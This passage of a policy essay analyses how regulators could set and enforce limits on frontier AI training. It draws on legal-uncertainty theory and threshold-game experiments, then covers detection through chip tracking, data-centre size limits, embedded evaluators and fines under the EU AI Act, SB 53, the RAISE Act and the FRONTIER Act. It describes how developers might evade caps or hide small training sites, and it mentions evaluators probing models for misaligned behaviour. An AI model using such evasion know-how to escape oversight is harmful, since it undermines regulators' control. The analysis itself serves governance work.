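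If the line is known, crossing it by even a little brings the full penalty of 15. Uncertainty spreads that penalty across the range where the line might be, so each tenfold increase carries an expected penalty of only 7.5, which is less than its benefit of 10.

A little uncertainty does much less harm. If the developer knows that the line lies in a narrow band around 10^26, it can stop safely at the bottom of the band and give up little. With a penalty of 15, stopping there is the better choice as long as the bottom is above about 3 × 10^25. If the bottom is lower, the safe option earns less than 5, and the developer does better by ignoring the rule and training at 10^27. Compliance therefore collapses once the band becomes too wide, rather than declining gradually as the rule gets vaguer.

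Lawyers know this problem from rules that demand "reasonable" care. The standard economic treatment is by Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. A working paper from the previous year, Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, sets out a model in which a company chooses a level of some harmful activity, x, before it knows how much the court will allow. If the court finds a violation, the company pays for all the harm, H. The chance of that finding, p, rises with x. At the level of activity that is best for society, the company's incentive to do slightly more is

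(1 − p) × H′ − p′ × H

where H′ and p′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of punishment rise with x. The first part is positive, because the company may escape paying for the extra harm it causes. The second part is negative, because holding back improves its chance of paying nothing at all. Whichever part is larger decides whether the company does too much or too little.

In older models of deterrence, the chance of punishment depended only on how hard the authorities looked, and the recommended remedy for weak detection was a proportionally larger penalty. Calfee and Craswell show that this remedy can deter too much when a company can lower its own chance of punishment by holding back. Risk-averse companies hold back even more.

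One of their results applies directly to catastrophic risks. If courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, companies may do too much or too little to prevent accidents, but they are most likely to do too little when the best policy brings the probability of an accident almost to zero. The expected harm at that point is so small that companies have little reason to make an effort to escape liability for it, and they can still hope not to be held liable. A rule meant to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe very low would have this problem if its penalties were based on expected harm.

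In the example, the developer's choice jumps from one end of the range to the other partly because every tenfold increase in size is assumed to be worth the same. Calfee and Craswell assume diminishing returns. If the value of extra size fell steadily, so that the first tenfold increase was worth 12.5 and the second 7.5, the developer would choose a size of about 3 × 10^26 under a penalty of 15 and about 3 × 10^25 under a penalty of 25. These errors are still in opposite directions, but they are smaller than in the example.

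The form of the penalty also matters. Calfee and Craswell consider a penalty that starts at zero on the line and grows with the size of the violation. Suppose that, in the original example, it grows by 20 for each tenfold increase beyond the line. A developer that doesn't know where the line is then faces an expected penalty of 5t², and its expected net gain, 10t − 5t², is highest at t = 1, which is 10^26. The developer stops where the overseer wanted it to, without being told where that was. But the overseer has to know what the developer stands to gain. If each tenfold increase were worth 15 instead of 10, the developer would go on to about 3 × 10^26 under the same penalty.

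*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) addresses whether to announce a figure at all. A rule's content is fixed before people act, while a court or regulator decides a standard's content afterwards, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP is a rule and a duty to train "safely" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to determine the right answer in advance. Under a standard, each company has to guess the answer, and whoever judges the case has to work it out later. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires.

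Writing a rule is easiest to justify when it will apply to many similar cases. Frontier training runs are few, and each differs from the last, which favours a standard over a rule. But a wrong guess about one of these runs could do great harm, and a penalty imposed afterwards may come too late to help.

Developers may prefer a clear limit, even a fairly strict one. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that greater uncertainty changes a company's behaviour only slightly but reduces its expected profit a good deal, because the regulator is more likely to disapprove of whatever it does. That would explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and accept worse terms to get them. In the example with a penalty of 25, the uncertain line leaves the developer with nothing, so it would be better off with a known line at 3 × 10^25, even though that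 is well below the middle of the range. An overseer that has not settled on a figure can therefore offer a clear limit as part of a negotiation.

### Where the danger begins

When the danger has a known threshold, the parties may not need an overseer. If crossing the threshold would ruin everyone, and avoiding it requires every party's restraint, each party has its own reason to hold back. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature enforcing the agreement. This works when the parties gain far more by avoiding the threshold than they give up to avoid it.

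Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The students first announced nonbinding group targets and individual pledges, then made their contributions in private. The instructions did not mention the climate.

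With a known threshold of 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one student gave far less than pledged. For ten other groups, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel picked the number after the contributions were in. None of them avoided the loss, and only one had any chance of doing so, at 7 percent. These groups contributed an average of 77 chips, compared with 151 when the threshold was known.

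The difference comes from each student's own payoff. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine have given 15 each, a student who holds back one chip saves less than €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it, plus the €0.05 return, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would gain if all the students bought more, even though no student gains by buying more alone.

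Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not undermine cooperation in the same way. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. Disagreement over how bad an AI catastrophe would be could still do harm. Some people in the AI debate think the danger is too small to bother with, but no student had grounds to think so, because even a €10 loss was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

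Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. Their theory predicts that groups can cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip (€15 / €0.95, or about 15.8 chips), and will fail if it is wider. They compared five ranges, all centred on 150 chips, with ten groups of ten students for each.

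| Possible thresholds | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Success disappears between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicts. Pledges also lose their value as the range widens. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a replication.

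An independent team has since found a weaker version of the effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six over ten rounds, so that players could see what the others were doing. Each player started with $40 and stood to lose 90 percent of what remained if the group missed the threshold. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90 percent of the groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 percent of the groups gave as much as $120. Average group contributions fell much less, from $119 to about $101.

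Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups got better information. Narrowing the range to $84 to $156 made little difference, with 40 percent of those groups reaching $120. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the figure to 70 percent, but with only ten groups in each condition, the increase was not statistically significant. Scientific estimates would have to be very precise to restore cooperation, and the ranges on today's capability estimates are far too wide.

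The same team's later experiment partly contradicts the earlier findings. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 adults online and put them in groups of five. When the threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of what the group owned, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions. All groups with a known threshold reached 100, as did 80 percent of those with an uncertain one. When the threshold averaged 150 tokens, three-quarters of the group's wealth, uncertainty cut the success rate from 64 percent to 28 percent. More than a third of the groups failed at this level even though they knew the threshold, so agreement on a threshold for AI may not be enough if staying below it means giving up most of the profits.

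Real thresholds are harder still, because nobody knows the odds. In the experiment reported in *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reports that other studies have found no significant difference between known and unknown odds. People also disagree about whether AI has a sharp danger threshold. Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015) varied the probability that a shared resource had a hidden threshold, from 10 percent to certainty, and found that this did not affect how likely people were to overuse it. But groups were more likely to agree on a plan at the start when the probability was high, and groups with a plan were more likely to avoid the threshold.

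### From students to AI companies

These experiments can show that a particular set of incentives changes behaviour, because most of them randomly assigned who faced the uncertain threshold and kept everything else the same. They are also evidence that talking does not solve the problem, since the students could all announce their intentions before they acted. They cannot show how often AI companies would cooperate, because the students risked €15 in a single one-hour session, while companies have shareholders, lawyers and years of dealings with the same rivals.

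Because there are few frontier developers, they may find it easier to watch one another and negotiate. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that a large emitter has a reason to cut its emissions if it trusts enough others to do the same, because its own cuts help prevent the catastrophe. The same could be true of a company that runs a large share of the world's training. But the dividing line in Barrett and Dannenberg's model depends on each player's own loss and costs, not on the number of players, so having few developers does not remove the incentive to let others hold back.

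The size of the stakes could matter more. If the students had stood to lose €150 each, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and cooperation would have been possible even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. By this reasoning, company leaders who expect an AI catastrophe to kill everyone, including them, should accept restraint even when the threshold is very uncertain. Leaders who think the danger is remote will value avoiding it much less. The games do not include this disagreement, because the experimenters gave every player the same figure for the loss.

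The games are too optimistic in another respect. A student who held back a chip kept a euro, whereas a developer that keeps training while its rivals stop may gain a lasting lead over them. Its reward for defecting therefore grows as the others become more cautious. Every player in the games also learns how much the others gave, while developers usually keep the size of their runs secret.

A government can set a clear threshold for penalties without knowing where the danger begins. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) criticizes the confusion of temperature targets, which governments choose, with physical properties of the climate. A government could likewise choose a cap of 10^26 FLOP while admitting that the danger might start at half or ten times that size. The cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but a penalty for exceeding it could still give each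 developer a self-interested reason to stay below it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement where the natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside the treaty.

An overseer that doesn't know the danger threshold still has to enforce its line consistently. *Effects of Threshold Uncertainty on Common-Pool Resources* (Adler Mandelbaum, 2014) describes an experiment in which a player acting as policymaker had to guess a resource's hidden threshold and could change the guess every round. When enforcement of these targets was sporadic, the resource ran out sooner and the players earned less. Sporadic enforcement of a training limit would leave AI developers unsure whether they will be punished for crossing it, as well as where the danger begins.

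### Erosion by small steps

Even a clear line can wear away if someone crosses it a little at a time. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling credited this tactic to children. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is in the water than before. Then he starts to wade, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. None of these steps seemed worth punishing. Schelling added that an intruder can test a commitment with a small trespass and, if it meets resistance, claim it was a mistake.

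Suppose a cap stands at 10^26 FLOP and a developer exceeds it by 10 percent, then keeps increasing its training compute by 10 percent at a time. Each step earns the developer about 0.4 on the scale of the earlier example and does the same amount of harm. Suppose also that the government would lose 2 in revenue and legal trouble by punishing the developer. If the government weighs each step separately, it never acts, and after 25 steps the developer is training at more than ten times the cap. If it measures every run from the original cap, it acts at the fifth step, when the accumulated harm passes 2 and the developer has reached about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

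That remedy requires an original line to measure from, and frontier AI has none. Without one, the natural comparison is with the last model that nobody objected to. Developers also improve models in small steps for ordinary commercial reasons. A regulator that had accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, would have found it hard to call the slightly more capable 3.6 intolerable. A developer can also describe another month of reinforcement learning as a minor update to a finished model.

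Schelling's answer was to divide the threat into small steps as well. In *An Essay on Bargaining* he considered a government that threatens to end all its aid to a country that misuses the money. Ending the aid would hurt both sides so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A small reduction for each small misuse is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, a few reductions will show that the threat is real without much harm to either side. A regulator could similarly take away a little of a developer's computing allowance each time the developer slightly exceeds the limit. This is close to the growing penalty in the worked example, so the same design helps with both an uncertain line and a slowly eroding one.

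### The case for deliberate vagueness

Some overseers may prefer not to say where the line is. Under a published cap of 10^26, every developer knows that 9.9 × 10^25 is allowed, and a company in a race will use all of it. If the danger begins at 5 × 10^25, the rule will have encouraged the whole industry to train past that point. Publishing the measure also invites the kind of workaround that Kaplan expects under a loss cap. A developer that doesn't know which measure or figure will count against it has to leave a margin below every limit that might apply.

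The worked example supports this argument when the penalty is 25, because the developer then stays at 10^25 under the uncertain line. In Calfee and Craswell's model, vagueness similarly makes companies cautious when even a slight violation carries a large penalty and each bit of restraint clearly lowers the chance of punishment. According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, however, the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and a regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains ambiguous. The article also finds that lower uncertainty generally leads to more compliance, so ambiguity that increases compliance is the exception.

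A vague threat must still come with an assurance that compliance is safe from punishment, so it works best when everyone knows a limit below which the threat doesn't apply. The government order over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rested on no published rule, so developers had no such limit to rely on. States also leave lines vague to deter one another, but unlike developers, they cannot appeal to a court if they guess wrong.

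An uncertain line may restrain careful companies more than reckless ones. Suppose two developers face the uncertain line from the example. One cares about its reputation and counts the penalty as 25, while the other counts only the fine, at 15. The careful developer stops at 10^25 and the reckless one goes to 10^27. A known line at 10^26 would have stopped both there. The vague rule gives the reckless developer a hundredfold lead in computation, which in a race may push the careful one to go past 10^25 too.

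The deterrent effect also weakens over time. Each time the overseer leaves a large run alone, other developers learn that they can use at least that much compute without being punished. If someone trains at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and goes unpunished, the careful developer's best choice rises from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25. To keep the line vague, the overseer would have to conceal its decisions not to act, and then the public could not tell whether it was doing its job.

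An overseer that only wants developers to stop earlier can achieve this more reliably by publishing a lower limit than by keeping the limit vague. Vagueness is easier to justify where companies would otherwise exploit how the measure is defined. For example, an overseer could publish a firm cap on computation and add a general ban on reaching the same capability by other means. Developers would then know how large a run they could plan, but not how far they could evade the cap through clever accounting.

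## Finding out what a developer is training

A penalty deters a developer only if the overseer has some chance of learning what the developer did. Outsiders can learn about a training run from company reports, records of chips and data centres, checks on what the chips are doing, evaluators inside the company and employees who speak up. Chip records can point to a run before it starts, while most company reports appear after it has finished.

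### Company reports

Developers usually publish a long document with each major model describing its test results and safeguards, and some also publish regular risk reports. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages. But Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) cites this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as evidence that a long report can be incomplete.

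METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of its February 2026 report (METR, 2026). The company had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. METR also read the public and private versions of the August report. It concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

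Published reports also come late. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. METR published those dates on November 5, more than three months after the first run ended.

A developer could tell an overseer much more in advance. Anthropic showed METR forecasts of how a future model would perform, so at least one company already produces the kind of document a regulator would want before a run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Five would have developers report their use of computation, and four would require an authority's approval before training. Such a declaration gives the overseer a planned size and a set of chips to check against, but the overseer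 still needs other evidence to verify it.

### Records of chips and data centres

AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. An overseer with access to these companies could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

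Even without such access, researchers can trace most frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips. The buildings that house the chips are harder to find. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large, visible ones.

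These records appear before a large run begins, but they show only how much computation a company could use. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress recently roughly doubled, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Someone who only counted chips would therefore have had no reason to expect the speedup.

### The smallest site an outsider can find

Koopmanschap and Barten wanted to know how small a training run could become before governments could no longer enforce a pause or another agreement. They split the task into three sub-problems:

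- preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that monitored data centres do not break the agreement;
- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Inspectors should still be able to monitor declared chips and track new ones as training runs shrink, because they can check each declared chip individually and new chips come from a handful of factories. Finding undeclared data centres gets much harder, because a small one looks like many other buildings. This difficulty therefore determines how small a run an agreement can cover.

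A data centre with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, can stand out in satellite images because of its cooling equipment. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but draw about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Operators remove the heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A row of towers is unusual beside such a small building, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s is harder to spot this way because it can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

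In a test of automated detection, a program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. An earlier estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for a government to examine one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. The figure also applies only if nobody is actively hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

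To compare this limit with a cap in FLOP, one has to assume how fast the chips work and for how long. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. Ten thousand chips would then deliver

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would use roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could double the total. The table shows how long 10,000 H100s would need to reach various limits under the original assumptions.

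| Limit on a run | Where it comes from | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Strictest cap in the eight proposals | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California threshold | 290 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Loosest caps in the eight proposals | 8 years |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is the easiest to police by looking for large buildings. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, and a site that size is very hard to miss. At the other extreme, a site with only 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. A government that set its cap at that level would have to rely on chip records and human sources instead.

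### What more efficient training does to the limit

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today. Training it in 90 days would require about 96,000 H100s, nearly ten times the detection limit. If better algorithms cut the computation by two-thirds each year, the same capability would need 32,000 H100s after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,600 after three. The site needed to train it would fall below the detection limit early in the third year.

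The overseer could lower the cap to keep up, but it would have to search for smaller sites and watch more companies. More efficient chips add to the problem, because cooling equipment reveals a site's heat, which depends on its electricity use. If new chips do twice as much work with the same electricity, a 10-megawatt site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest run that could escape notice doubles. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that training methods needing less communication between chips will make large runs less likely to need a large building.

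How soon this matters depends on the capability. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a site at the detection limit could have trained any of those in under ten months. But the public already knows who the leading developers are and where many of their data centres are, so for these companies an overseer mostly needs to find out what happens inside the buildings.

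### Checks on how the chips are used

An inspector in a data centre can watch the chips through tamper-proof cameras, measure the flow of electricity and network traffic, or read monitoring devices built into the chips. Because these checks work while a run is under way, they could reveal a forbidden run in time to stop it. Pretraining is relatively easy to recognise, since thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly for weeks. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of its computation generates attempts at tasks, which resembles answering customers' requests.

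An inspector can also audit a run after the developer has declared it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. The inspector starts from one copy, repeats a short stretch of training and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If it does, the declared data and method very probably produced that part of the model. Cryptographic versions of this check are meant to confirm what the developer ran without exposing its secrets.

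Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a combination of such checks would be enough at a monitored site, though they say the designs are unfinished. As a last resort, the overseer could cut the power without knowing what the chips were computing. Even a complete record of the computation would not show what the model can do or whether it is safe, and it would cover only the chips under inspection.

### Evaluators inside the company

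In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In November Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, but for now the arrangements are voluntary.

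An embedded evaluator could learn of a run while the company is still planning it, then read the training data, test partly trained versions and ask the engineers why they made changes, which the outside methods do not allow.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the proposal. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

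OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an article by Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved copies of the model and records of its attempts at tasks. Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models.

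This access lets assessors examine parts of training that satellites and chip counters cannot detect, but it is narrower than Altman promised. Mowshowitz points out that the projects are short, that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators. An assessor who studies one selected run also cannot tell what else the company is training. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so later ones may cover more.

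The companies also choose their evaluators and largely set the terms. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay its first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that companies that do other significant business with a laboratory should not evaluate it. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models.

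### What METR could see at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project began before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it, but it is the best available example of what deep access can achieve.

METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also saw staff surveys, counts of the code employees produced, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself. Its researchers held about 15 interviews on agreed topics, which excluded some particularly sensitive ones. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic declined to share relevant information in only a small number of cases.

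This access changed the findings. The document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate, which included newer, unreleased models, was 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could also discount informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. It treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally faster.

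METR's view of what might soon slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived. An inspector who had stopped at any of those points might have reported a different conclusion.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also added a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss.

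McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. His concern is reasonable, but it means companies have the most reason to withhold the evidence outsiders most need.

The surviving evidence is not enough to redo the analysis, so a reader who suspects that METR's estimate is too high or too low cannot test another interpretation of the data. In the report, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR wrote that much of the redacted material allowed several plausible interpretations. Its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it into a single picture.

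Deep access does not always end this way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That project was about whether AI agents used inside the companies posed a danger, while the later one was about what was making Anthropic's research faster, which is much closer to a trade secret. An overseer trying to limit the pace of development would need the second kind of information.

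A regulator with legal powers could read the full report in confidence, and Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic. But rival developers would still have to take the regulator's word that Anthropic was keeping to a limit.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal a training run at any stage, even when it is only a plan discussed in a meeting. They may also know why the company made a choice, which matters if a rule depends on intent. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include whistleblower protections. But most employees see only part of a project, and an overseer may struggle to confirm what they report without access to the company's records. A small site also has fewer people who could come forward.

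Outside evaluators depend on frank conversations with a developer's employees to know which records to ask for. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for, in its account, breaking rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Even so, the dispute could discourage employees from talking to evaluators.

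### From finding a run to proving a violation

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a developer has spent two months on reinforcement learning with an existing model. The evaluator knows the number of chips, the data, the scoring procedure and the results. If the law caps total computation, the evaluator can calculate the total and check it against the cap. If the law forbids "unsafe" training, or orders a pause without defining one, the evaluator still knows what the developer did but can't tell whether it was allowed. Koopmanschap and Barten avoid this problem by taking a compute threshold as given.

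METR encountered a version of this problem in its investigation. After reading the report, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Whether it has depends on how one interprets the policy as well as on the data.

The chance of a penalty is therefore the chance of finding the run multiplied by the chance of proving that it broke the rule. In the first worked example, a developer no longer gained by breaking the rule once the chance of a penalty reached 20 percent. If evaluators raise the chance of finding the run to 90 percent, but a court would agree only one time in five that the run was forbidden, the chance of a penalty is 18 percent and the developer still gains by breaking the rule.

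Greater access to an honest developer's records can even make the developer worse off when the rule is vague. The records will contain many decisions that a hostile official could call unsafe, and each one adds to the risk that the developer is punished despite complying. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained their restrictions mainly by the need to protect trade secrets, but a developer with no secrets would also have reason to withhold records if it could not tell which ones might count against it.

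## Legal penalties and stop orders

An overseer can use evidence about a training run to put pressure on a developer only if the law penalizes what the developer did. Most laws written so far let a government fine a developer for failing to publish its safety plans or to follow them, but not for training a model that is too dangerous. Some American bills would also let the government order a developer to stop.

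The EU AI Act's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lets the European Commission fine developers. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, relies on the state's attorney general to enforce it. A similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January.

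| Law or bill | Who it covers | What it punishes | Maximum fine | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk" | Breaking the Act's duties, withholding information or access, ignoring a required measure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed for unreleased models |
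| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; fines only above $500 million in annual revenue | Missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Reports cover internal use; no limit on training |
| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California, plus registration before developing |
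| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger spenders | As in California, plus refusing audits or access | $1 million per violation per day | Registration before developing |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Any developer of such a model | Disobeying the order | $10 million per violation per day, and prison for individuals | Yes |

### Fines for breaking a company's own rules

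Because SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own risk thresholds, what counts as a violation depends on what the company wrote in its safety framework. For example, a company that skips a particular weapons test before heavy internal use breaks the law if its framework promised that test, but not otherwise. The company may also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

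Fining a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The attorney general can fine Anthropic only for breaking the framework it wrote for the state, though having two documents doesn't show that the company behaves worse.

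New York's legislature has brought its RAISE Act close to California's law. New York requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and its new AI office can write rules that require more reporting. The act also forbids a large developer to develop a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. This requirement applies during training, but the statement mostly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

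The FRONTIER Act comes closer to setting a danger threshold. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard allows more risk as the benefits grow. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

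A company would not owe a fine for failing this standard. The bill's list of violations covers refusing to hire an evaluator, denying it access and not answering its reports. A company that receives a bad report has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. Mowshowitz objected in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill does not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below some level.

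The EU's AI Act depends less on a company's own promises. It requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks, so a provider could follow its own framework and still break the law. But the Act doesn't specify how much they must reduce the risks, and the Commission has to find that a violation was intentional or negligent before it can impose a fine. Refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model is itself a violation, which matters because developers have so far decided how much outsiders can see. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This keeps the model from customers in Europe but does not stop the company from training its successor.

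### What the fines cost a developer

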